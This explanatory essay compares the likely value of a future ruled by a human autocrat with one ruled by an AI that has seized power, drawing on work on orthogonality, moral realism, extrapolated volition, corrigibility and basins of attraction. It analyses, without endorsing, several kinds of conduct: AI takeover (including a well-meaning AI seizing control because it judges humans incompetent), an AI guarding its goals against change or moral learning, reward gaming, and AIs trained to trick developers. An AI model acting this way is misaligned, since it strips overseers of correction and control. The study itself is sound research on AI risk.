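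The orthogonality thesis is easy to defend if Hume was right about motivation, because no amount of knowledge would then create a new final goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, its intelligence might never lead it to the beliefs that motivate, or its design might be so strange that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires. *the domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large share of the possible pairings of intelligence and goals. Bostrom's answer is that an agent could plan perfectly and still lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts fully.

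The thesis is only about what is logically possible. It refutes the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral, but it doesn't establish how probable a moral one is. That probability depends on how the AI acquired its goals and whether it would revise them.

Dung discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collects points. Dung admits that training a system to handle many complex real-world tasks might restrict which rewards would work. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects something roughly similar: learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so a system with high general intelligence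 would be hard to build without some moral sensitivity. Nobody has settled this, and a good part of the probability in step 3 depends on it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence would use its existing goals to decide whether to change them. He is responding to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who argue that a mind better than ours at nearly everything would also be better at ethics, and so would recognize that making paperclips is a poor goal and change it. Häggström replies that an AI that wants only paperclips, when considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead, would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips. That would usually mean keeping its current goal. If it switched because ecosystems were worthier, that would show it had never wanted only paperclips.

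This argument is weaker when applied to a human. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and Häggström thinks this confusion makes us comparatively easy to influence. A dictator who isn't sure what he ultimately wants might listen to a moral argument. But the AI may be confused too. Davidson expects real training to produce a jumble of drives, unlike the paperclip maximiser's single goal, which it understands exactly. Such an AI has no single standard by which to reject new drives, so its chance of changing for the better might not be far below the dictator's.

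A developer or a tutor could also try to instil a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. This desire would motivate a ruler to act on moral knowledge even if externalism and the Humean theory are both true. Smith thinks it would be a "fetish" for a good person to care only about doing what is right and not directly about justice or the people she loves. Smith may be right, but the desire would be very useful in someone with power over the whole future. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people today generally don't behave as if they had this desire, and instead want more of the things they like, including their own power. An AI would have it only if training had instilled it and the AI had kept it through whatever made it seize power.

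The AI may have an advantage at step 4. Häggström dismisses the possibility that an AI would revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. Humans often sincerely decide to change and then don't.

### When the truth is unwelcome

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives another reason to doubt that a ruler would complete both steps 2 and 3. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if realism is true, the correct morality is probably far from what people currently want, and would seem very weird, even alien, to most of them. If internalism is also true, learning the correct morality would give people motives they don't want, so they may prefer not to learn it. A similar reluctance may explain why we dislike lectures about our duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people can learn the correct morality and ignore it,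 just as some of us believe we should give more to charity but don't.

Assuming internalism therefore helps the parity argument by making step 3 easier, but it also gives a ruler a reason to avoid step 2, which an autocrat can easily do. Even if he let his superintelligent advisers explain, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would be convinced unless he already strongly wanted to defer to a wiser version of himself. An argument that would persuade him after millions of years of thought may not persuade him in an afternoon. They compare convincing him to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

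An AI with a definite goal would have a more calculated reason to stay ignorant of moral truth. Bostrom explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. If the AI predicted that fully understanding morality would change its goals, it would have the same reason to avoid that understanding as to avoid being reprogrammed.

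Valuable experiences, one of the possible causes of broad convergence, might overcome this resistance. If feeling something good is enough to make a mind believe that it is good, a ruler who felt something wonderful would recognize its value without having to be persuaded by argument. Self-interest would then give him much of the motivation to pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident in it.

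Discovering the value of pleasure by experiencing it would probably lead an autocrat to do more for himself than for everyone else. He might pursue his own bliss without creating more happy lives. The best experiences may also be ones he couldn't have while remaining human, just as a bat can't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. An AI could learn from experience in this way only if it were conscious. If it can feel, it might discover the value of pleasure as we do, and perhaps discover kinds of pleasure that we can't have. An AI that feels nothing could read every description of joy ever written without experiencing joy.

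### An illustrative chain

To illustrate how the steps combine, suppose moral realism has a 0.5 probability of being true. If it is true, suppose the AI discovers the moral truth with probability 0.9, because it reasons so well, and the autocrat with probability 0.6, because he may refuse to look. Suppose also that, having discovered it, the AI has a 0.2 chance of caring enough to act on it and the autocrat has a 0.4 chance. These last two probabilities cover steps 3 and 4 together.

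- AI: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09
- Autocrat: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

The autocrat is a third more likely than the AI to act on moral truth. His advantage in motivation, a factor of 2, outweighs the AI's advantage in discovery, a factor of 1.5. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | AI | Autocrat | Autocrat ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.33 |
| Realism is certain | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.33 |
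| AI is certain to discover the truth | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Autocrat's discovery rises to 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 |
| AI's motivation falls to 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.12 | 5.33 |
| AI's motivation rises to 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| AI's motivation rises to 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The probability of realism multiplies both sides, so it changes the difference between the two results but not their ratio. Of the other numbers, the AI's motivation affects the comparison most. Doubling any number in a product doubles the result, so each number's influence depends on how far it could plausibly move. The AI's chance of discovery is already 0.9 and can't rise much. Its motivation could be close to zero, if a typical AI holds on to its goals as firmly as Häggström's paperclip maximiser, or quite high, if Railton is right and training leaves it caring about what it learns. The results for the AI and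 the autocrat are equal when the AI's motivation is about 0.27, well inside that range.

A strong internalist would say instead that an AI unmoved by morality never really discovered it, so the chance of discovery is 0.18 and the chance of motivation after discovery is 1. Multiplied by 0.5, this is still 0.09. The debate about amoralists therefore doesn't affect the result unless someone combines the externalist's 0.9 for discovery with the internalist's 1 for motivation.

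Opinion polls are also a poor source for the motivation figure. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. But each number in the chain is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also accept only the weaker versions of their view, which might not apply to an AI or a tyrant.

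Suppose that a ruler who acts on moral truth achieves the best possible future and that any other ruler achieves nothing. Then the value retained is 0.09 under an AI (v_A) and 0.12 under a human autocrat (v_H), so the value gap is 0.03 and the loss ratio is 0.91/0.88, or about 1.03. This assumption assigns no value to the cases, making up half the probability, in which there is no moral truth. In those cases, any value has to come from what the ruler, or the rest of us, would want after reflection.

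## Where idealized reflection leads if there is no moral truth

If there is no moral truth, the future a ruler would create would be worthless to the rest of us only if his values and ours would have almost nothing in common after reflection.

### From an ideal observer to an ideal self

Philosophers have long tried to define value by what someone would want under better conditions. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right, roughly, if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An AI could meet every condition except the last and react quite differently, but its reaction wouldn't count under Firth's definition.

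David Lewis did not require impartiality. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a 1989 symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston, he held that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he meant wanting to want it, and the ideal condition was to imagine it as fully as possible. What is valuable therefore depends on who "we" are, and Lewis allowed that something valuable for one group may not be valuable for another if their dispositions differ.

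Smith made the bolder claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we imply that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that reflection has made as coherent as possible. If such people wouldn't converge, nobody has reasons of this kind and there are no moral facts. Smith was optimistic that they would converge, partly because argument has already brought people to agree about matters such as slavery.

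David Sobel objected in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had given no good reason to expect convergence. Two people can each remove every inconsistency from their desires and still end up with different desires. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had already doubted that even one person could reach the ideal state. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. For example, she could not experience a sheltered life as the person living it does while remembering many other lives.

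In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the view that things are valuable, relative to a person, because she would want or endorse them after some such idealization "idealizing subjectivism". The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring. But some people's values would stay the same however much they learned. On this view, a perfectly consistent sadist who knows all the facts makes no mistake when he pursues suffering.

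### Extrapolating everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used a similar idea to say what a superintelligent AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Suppose we could look inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to one day hate nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

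Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. The last condition means the AI would model how people argue with and influence one another. It would then act only where the resulting wishes cohere.

Three quantities affect how much the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. Coherence is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition, so a mild and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by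 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky would also have the AI require less confidence to forbid something than to command it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Where wishes conflict, the AI mostly does not intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which nearly everyone would want not to be eaten by a paperclip maximiser but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the paperclip maximiser and leave the toppings alone. In a remark on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that if reflection could lead to several different outcomes,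 the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

Extrapolating everyone's values doesn't require the strong convergence that Smith hoped for. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would converge on a single grand moral theory. If their extrapolated values agreed on little, the AI would prevent some disasters and lay down a few rules, and people would have to decide the rest for themselves.

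### Extrapolating one ruler

An autocrat could tell his AI to extrapolate only his own volition. Yudkowsky discusses a man called Dennis, who thinks that fairness means Dennis owning the world. Even a completely selfish person would tell the programmers to ignore people like Dennis if he couldn't name himself in his advice. Arbital makes a related point about coalitions: Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition and not Bob's, so they may as well agree to include everyone. These are good arguments for people who need one another's cooperation, but an autocrat who already controls the AI doesn't need anyone else to agree.

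His eccentricities would also face no opposition from other people. Forethought points out that some people might want to own more and more galaxies, like collector's items, or to see ever more shrines to themselves. Such wishes would meet strong objections if the AI extrapolated eight billion people, but if it extrapolated one man, the only objections would come from other parts of his own mind. The process would also lose much of the benefit of growing up together. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell.

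If all humans would converge completely, extrapolating the autocrat's values would give the same answer as extrapolating everyone's. Some people think the answers would still be close without complete convergence if the ruler were fairly decent, because he would want other people's wishes to count and his selfish desires would use only a tiny share of the universe's resources. The behaviour of the very rich is weak evidence against this. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. But a billionaire has very little compared with someone who owns a galaxy, and may still have uses for the money.

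A small minority of terrible people could also cancel out a great deal of convergence. A 2023 note by Yudkowsky on Arbital, which credits Thomas Cederborg, discusses a way of bargaining between moral views that starts from the prospect of a randomly chosen dictator. Suppose that 99 per cent of people would create a heaven worth 1, and that the other 1 per cent want a hell for everyone but themselves, worth −100. The expected value of the random draw is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Yudkowsky worries that the 1 per cent could use this starting point to extort everyone else. In an autocracy, one person really does take power, and ruthless people are more likely than others to be that person. On these numbers, v_H would be negative even though nearly all humans agreed.

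### What humans share

The case for human-only convergence begins with the complexity of human motives. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. If programmers copied ten of them into an AI but left out the love of liberty, the AI might protect us from harm but take away our liberty. Two humans who disagree about liberty both have that drive, along with curiosity, sympathy, boredom and others, so each can appeal to motives the other shares. A mind built differently might understand all their arguments without being moved by any of them.

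Yudkowsky also argues that value is fragile, meaning that a future can lose nearly all its worth if it lacks one ingredient. A civilisation without boredom, for instance, might replay one highly optimised experience forever. If he is right, a future in which humans shape the goals has a large advantage over one in which AIs do.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks how many humans this argument applies to, as well as AIs. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine that has no contact with reality. If they still felt that way after reflection, their ideal future would be almost worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, even though they share his genes, his culture and some of his social circle.

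The problem comes from optimising hard, because two sets of values that agree about every ordinary choice can still recommend completely different uses of a galaxy. Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to San Francisco train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Classical utilitarians want to cure painful diseases, and so do negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

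People can also have the same desires and want incompatible things. Bob and Sally may both want pleasure and status, but each wants them for themselves. Two would-be emperors with identical psychologies can still disagree about who should be emperor. Our shared biology gives us many self-interested motives, and anyone who argues that reflection makes human values converge would have to show that it weakens them.

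Some people also expect AI values to go wrong because AI minds will be a mess of competing drives, and small details could affect where such a mind ends up as it removes its internal conflicts. Carlsmith notes that human minds are much the same. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, so reality tends to correct them, but if there is no moral truth, nothing comparable corrects our values. Our biology might also change while we reflect. Forethought expects that some people will remain basically human, while others will enhance themselves or upload their minds and then modify them in many different ways.

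Carlsmith doesn't conclude that humans are paperclip maximisers to one another. He thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe. His complaint is that human convergence is a convenient empirical hypothesis which its supporters have not defended. (Surveys and experiments can at least test whether people agree more when they think more.)

A commenter on the essay objects that if other people's different values made them a danger to us, population growth would be bad for each of us, and we would be better off living among 800 million people than among 8 billion. The commenter doubts that we would. This is a sensible reply to anyone who fears difference as such, but it does little to reduce worries about autocracy. Billions of strangers with odd values benefit us partly because none of them can impose those values on everyone else. Carlsmith emphasizes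 this balance of power, which no longer exists under an autocrat.

### Two utilitarians and the best experience

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought give a more precise argument against convergence. They suppose that two people, here called Ruth and Omar, have reflected and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. Each has a galaxy to fill, and they already agree on far more than most moral philosophers do.

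They must first decide what pleasure is. Suppose they agree on that too, and also that the right computation is enough to produce it. They must then work out which brains, or other physical structures, yield the most pleasure for a given amount of energy. Much of this is engineering, which full information would settle once they knew which experiences they wanted to produce. But they still have to choose those experiences, and the options include kinds that nobody has ever had. Ruth turns out to prefer a state of serene absorption, while Omar prefers a kind of ecstasy.

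If there is no moral truth, neither experience is objectively better, and no further fact about ecstasy could show Ruth that she has scored it too low. Human nature gave them shared reactions to food, friendship and pain, but those reactions are very little help in ranking a trillion alien forms of bliss. MacAskill and Moorhouse think expecting two people to make the same choice here is like expecting them to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack. They call open questions like this "free parameters". Other moral theories have more of them, such as how to trade pleasure against knowledge or beauty, and exactly how fast the value of each additional amount of a good declines.

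The argument shows fairly convincingly that Ruth and Omar would choose different experiences. How much this matters depends on how much Ruth values Omar's galaxy. If she thinks his ecstasy is 80 per cent as good as her serenity, his rule would suit her well. If she thinks it is only a ten-thousandth as good, his galaxy would be little better to her than one full of paperclips. MacAskill and Moorhouse need something closer to the second figure, which they get by assuming that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value. The example of the two utilitarians isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

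Ruth and Omar might also notice that their preferences came from accidents, such as which experiences they tried first, and decide to count serenity and ecstasy equally. In a footnote to *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers the possibility that human reflection would try to avoid conclusions that depend on the path taken, and calls this another convenient hypothesis. An anti-realist also has to tolerate some accidents. Ruth could have ended up caring about paperclips, and she presumably doesn't want to give them equal weight.

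### Choosing how to reflect

Ruth and Omar could also disagree about how to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several choices that any method requires: how to resolve conflicts between one's preferences, how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far one is willing to move from one's starting point. An objectively correct method would remove this difficulty, but people usually become anti-realists because they doubt that morality has objectively correct answers, so it would be odd for them to accept one here.

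Carlsmith looks for a privileged method of idealization and doesn't find one. Full information looks like the best candidate, but a person who had it would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines meeting such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors. This world computes something that galaxy Joe can't explain, except that it is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious. He insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may see something precious that ordinary Joe can't, or he may have gone mad. If value is whatever the ideal self would want, there is no independent fact to check him against.

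The order in which someone learns things may also matter. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no false statements and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it opened her eyes. We can't decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel without already favouring one of these judgements.

If we let people choose their own methods, their preferences about methods would conflict too, and some would choose to fix their beliefs permanently before they had learned much. We could say they wouldn't choose that method if they were wiser, but then we need to define "wiser", and the definition becomes circular. Asking whether the idealized person approves of the method that produced her is too easy a test. A man brainwashed into maximising paperclips will approve of the brainwashing, since it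 led him to value paperclips.

This makes v_H harder to define than the earlier comparison suggested. The same autocrat could reach different values by routes that he might each regard as ideal. Carlsmith sees some hope that a person's plausible ideal selves would partially agree. Hardly any of them would want to spend the universe's resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about galaxy Joe's mirrors.

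### Whether human-only convergence is really the least plausible

MacAskill and Moorhouse rank human-only convergence as less likely than the other two scenarios, in which nearly everyone converges or nearly no one does. If the best futures are a tiny target, shared human preferences aren't precise enough to lead everyone to it. Something in the world itself, such as strong arguments or felt value, would have to lead people there, and the same thing should then lead aliens and AIs there too.

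This reasoning has a gap even if the target is tiny. If minds converge because of how good experiences feel, then humans and aliens who feel things might converge, while an AI that feels nothing would not. This isn't strictly human-only convergence, because the aliens converge too, but it has the same effect on a comparison between a human autocrat and an unfeeling AI.

Reflection could end in a wider range of places if it has to settle many separate questions about value. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a typical person ends up disagreeing with the human autocrat on 3 of these questions and with the AI on 20. By that person's standards, each disagreement multiplies the value of the future by a factor r, which is less than 1. If each ruler reflects and acts on the result, the future retains r³ of its value under the autocrat and r²⁰ under the AI.

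| Value left after each disagreement (r) | v_H | v_A | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | about 0.000001 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The first row resembles the world that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. Humans are much closer to one another than to the AI, but they gain almost nothing from it. At 0.9, a shared psychology is enough to make human rule far better, even though no one's values have strictly converged with anyone else's. At 0.99, even AI rule does well. MacAskill and Moorhouse's ranking therefore depends on value being narrowly concentrated. If value is only moderately concentrated, something very like human-only convergence becomes quite plausible, and that is also the case in which who rules matters most.

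The gap also depends on the count of 20. An AI that learned most of its values from human writing might disagree with us on only 5 questions. With r at 0.9, it would then retain 0.59 of the value, and the gap would shrink from 0.61 to 0.14. The model also weights all disagreements equally, though some surely matter more than others. A ruler who sees no value in consciousness would lose much more value than one who prefers a slightly different kind of bliss.

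For many people today, value is probably less concentrated than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who would call the future great as long as she liked her own part of it and the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. He considers this view coherent, though perhaps less tenable than it first appears.

Scoring futures by gambles makes the disagreement easier to see. A pleasant, free and prosperous future scores 0.00001 only if it is no better than a one-in-100,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Most people would refuse to trade such a future for that gamble. Anyone who would refuse even at fifty-fifty odds must score that future above 0.5.

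But they might change their minds after reflection, and only their reflective values count here. Forethought thinks it plausible that reflection with superintelligent help would make people much more likely to care about the future in proportion to its resources, which would make their targets narrower. Yet MacAskill expects his own reflective values to be closer to common sense if there is no broad convergence. If that is true of most people, the absence of moral truth would make human disagreement less harmful than the free-parameter argument suggests. Even then, Moorhouse's easily satisfied person would still need a ruler who leaves her part of the world alone.

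### Whether a ruler would accept the result

If there are no moral truths for a ruler to miss, it is much harder to say that he is making a mistake by refusing to reflect. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. This is reassuring for a decent man with a monstrous ideal self, but a tyrant could use the same reasoning to reject an ideal self that was kind and generous.

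The autocrat's AI systems probably wouldn't stop him. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop answering back and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky thinks such a genie isn't really helping Fred, and sees little moral difference between murder by genie and murder by bullet. An autocrat with obedient AI would be in Fred's position. The AI could tell him what he would want after a million years of thought, but he could order it to stop.

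An AI that had seized power might have less choice about reflecting than a human autocrat would. If its drives conflicted, it would need to resolve the conflict to pursue any large plan, and this could change its values whether or not it set out to improve them. An autocrat can tolerate his contradictions for much longer, particularly if everyone around him is rewarded for ignoring them.

Whether an autocrat's refusal to reflect is bad for everyone else depends on where reflection would have led him. If reflection makes human values converge with each other but not with those of AIs, his refusal loses the main advantage of having a human in charge. If human values don't converge, an unreflective ruler who likes seeing healthy, prosperous subjects might suit most people better than one who has reflected for a million years and wants to use the galaxies for something most people don't value.

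## Starting values and basins of attraction

The values a ruler reaches through reflection may depend on the values they start with. If minds that start with fairly similar values end up agreeing, a small flaw in an AI's training would do little lasting harm. If they drift apart, even a human or AI that starts with decent values could end up with bad ones.

### A model with one dimension

When a mind repeatedly revises its values by the same rule, an attractor is a set of values that the rule leaves unchanged and that nearby values move towards. Its basin contains all the starting values that lead to it, and a boundary separates one basin from another.

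In the simplest case, a single number x describes a mind's values, with attractors at −1 and 1 and a boundary at 0. One rule that produces this pattern for starting values between about −1.7 and 1.7 adds half of x − x³ to x in each round of reflection. A person who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and settles at 1. A person who starts at −0.1 takes the same steps in the other direction and settles at −1. The two end up far apart even though they started with similar values and neither made a mistake.

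The person at 0.1 starts four times as far from someone at 0.9 as from someone at −0.1, yet ends up agreeing with the one at 0.9. In this model, whether two minds converge depends only on whether a boundary lies between their starting values, so how much they disagree today may be a poor predictor of whether they will agree after reflection.

Now suppose developers try to give an AI the same values as the person at 0.1, but miss by a random amount. The AI's starting point follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4. Even though the developers are right on average, the AI starts above 0, and so shares the person's basin, only about 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how this chance changes with other illustrative numbers.

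| Mean of the AI's start | Standard deviation | Chance of ending at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 89% |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 40% |

More precise training helps, and so does aiming at a point further from the boundary. Nobody knows where the real boundaries are, so it's unclear how precise the training would have to be.

Humans vary too. If their starting values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 84 per cent of them end at 1 and the rest at −1. Two random humans end up agreeing 73 per cent of the time, and a random human agrees with a random AI from the first row 57 per cent of the time. This pattern is weaker than human-only convergence, in which nearly all humans would share a basin and nearly all AIs would start outside it. Under broad convergence, one basin would hold a large share of all minds. With no convergence, the basins would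 be so small and numerous that hardly any two minds would share one.

Real values have many dimensions, which could make agreement much rarer. If an AI had to start on the right side of ten independent boundaries, with a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed 0.6 per cent of the time.

### Being correctable and having good values

Christiano used the idea of a basin to argue for optimism about AI. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and helps them stay in control. Such an AI doesn't have to share its overseer's values exactly. Even if it has only a rough idea of what she wants, it knows that she would like it to have a better one, so it helps her improve it. It also tries to build successors that share her preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano compares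 this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

Christiano thinks the AI wouldn't need a subtle understanding of ethics to stay in this basin. It is fairly easy to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off, and that people don't want their AI to mislead them. But an AI that cooperates only because it expects this to achieve its own long-term goals isn't safe, because if those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries. Christiano also grants that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and says developers would have to design AI systems so that likely errors don't have this effect.

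Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* seems to take the opposite view. It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom, a mind that wants to feel as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has, and a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He claims that more than one such loss would be ruinous by itself, but not that every one would be. He also thinks the lost values would not return, because nothing would be left that wanted them back. In the model's terms, this means that values outside the human basin would never move into it.

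Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just a few such qualities. That would make the range of acceptable starting values somewhat wider, since an AI would need the right few qualities but not an exact copy of human values.

Christiano's argument is about willingness to be corrected and Yudkowsky's is about final values, so both could be right. An AI with a poor grasp of what we want might be safe while people could still correct it, but the same AI might produce nothing of value if it alone controlled the universe.

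Fragility is also a separate question from where reflection leads. Nearly all minds might reach one of two attractors, each worthless by the standards of the other, or they might scatter across a thousand end points that are all nearly as good as each other. The model predicts which minds end up at 1 and which at −1, but not how much a mind at 1 would like a future built by a mind at −1 or 0.95.

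Values that agree about ordinary choices might still favor very different uses of a galaxy, and the best argument for this fragility that Carlsmith has seen is called extremal Goodhart. A superintelligence would search a far larger range of options than people ordinarily face, and over that range the two sets of values might stop being correlated. The best option by one set would then be no better than a random option by the other. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation would break down. Katja Grace, who questions the traditional case for fragility in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, has noted that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different". Each example removes an entire ingredient of human values. Training might more often leave an AI with all the ingredients in slightly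 wrong proportions, and it is less obvious that this would be a disaster.

Christiano's basin is less useful for comparing rulers than it seems. An autocrat's AI systems already obey him and will get better at working out what he wants, but nothing in that process corrects the autocrat himself. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) argues more generally that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose values may be distorted. The overseer may have absorbed a bad ideology, may prefer advisers who agree with him, or may innocently try a new experience that changes him for the worse. A corrigible AI therefore leads to good values only if human values have a broad basin of their own. If they do, an AI that had learned human values imperfectly might also benefit from that basin, which would weaken the case for preferring corrigible AI.

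A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guesses that the basin is very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others. The commenter thinks it is harder to go wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular moral questions, and that a mind with good enough principles could find its other mistakes. If so, this would favour AIs or autocrats who reason well and are curious about their own errors, even if their present values are poor.

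An AI that has seized power no longer accepts correction, so it is outside Christiano's basin of attraction. His argument is a reason to think AI takeover is less likely, but it doesn't raise v_A or v_H.

### Why a human ruler might be worse

Davidson begins his case against human rulers by comparing the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. Ordinary life still rewards some selfishness, because other people can't read our thoughts or watch us all the time. Developers can monitor an AI constantly during training and reward it for kindness and honesty far more than life rewards any human. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does, and thought the chatbots of early 2025 already did. (Experiments on the values of AI models have had more mixed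 results.) He sees a risk that developers will reward superhuman AI systems for tricking them, but thinks each generation of AI might help supervise the next.

However, neither a human nor an AI that seized power would have average values. Davidson draws two bell curves, one for how good human values are and one for how good AI values are. The AI curve has a higher mean but is wider, because we know much less about what future AI systems will care about. A line marks how bad a mind's values must be before it would seize power.

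This can reverse the comparison. For example, suppose human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If minds below −1 seize power, 16 per cent of each group does so. Those humans average −1.5 and those AIs average −2.1. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole are better.

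Davidson draws this line but says it isn't quite the right way to think about takeover, because anyone with ambitious long-term goals, good or bad, could achieve more of them by ruling the world. Most minds hold back because they are committed to cooperating and to respecting the law and other people's freedom. An AI devoted to human welfare might take over because it lacked that commitment and thought we were managing things badly. So a takeover is strong evidence that training in obedience failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI has bad final values. Obedience may also be harder to instil than good values, because an AI with almost any goal has some reason to resist people who might change that goal. This problem needn't stop developers from giving the AI a good goal.

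We can add this to the example by supposing that the least obedient 16 per cent of each group seize power. The correlation in the table measures how strongly disobedience is associated with bad values. A correlation of 1 means that the least obedient minds also have the worst values, as with the line on the graph, and 0 means that obedience and values are unrelated.

| Correlation | Average values of humans who take over | Average values of AIs that take over |
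|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

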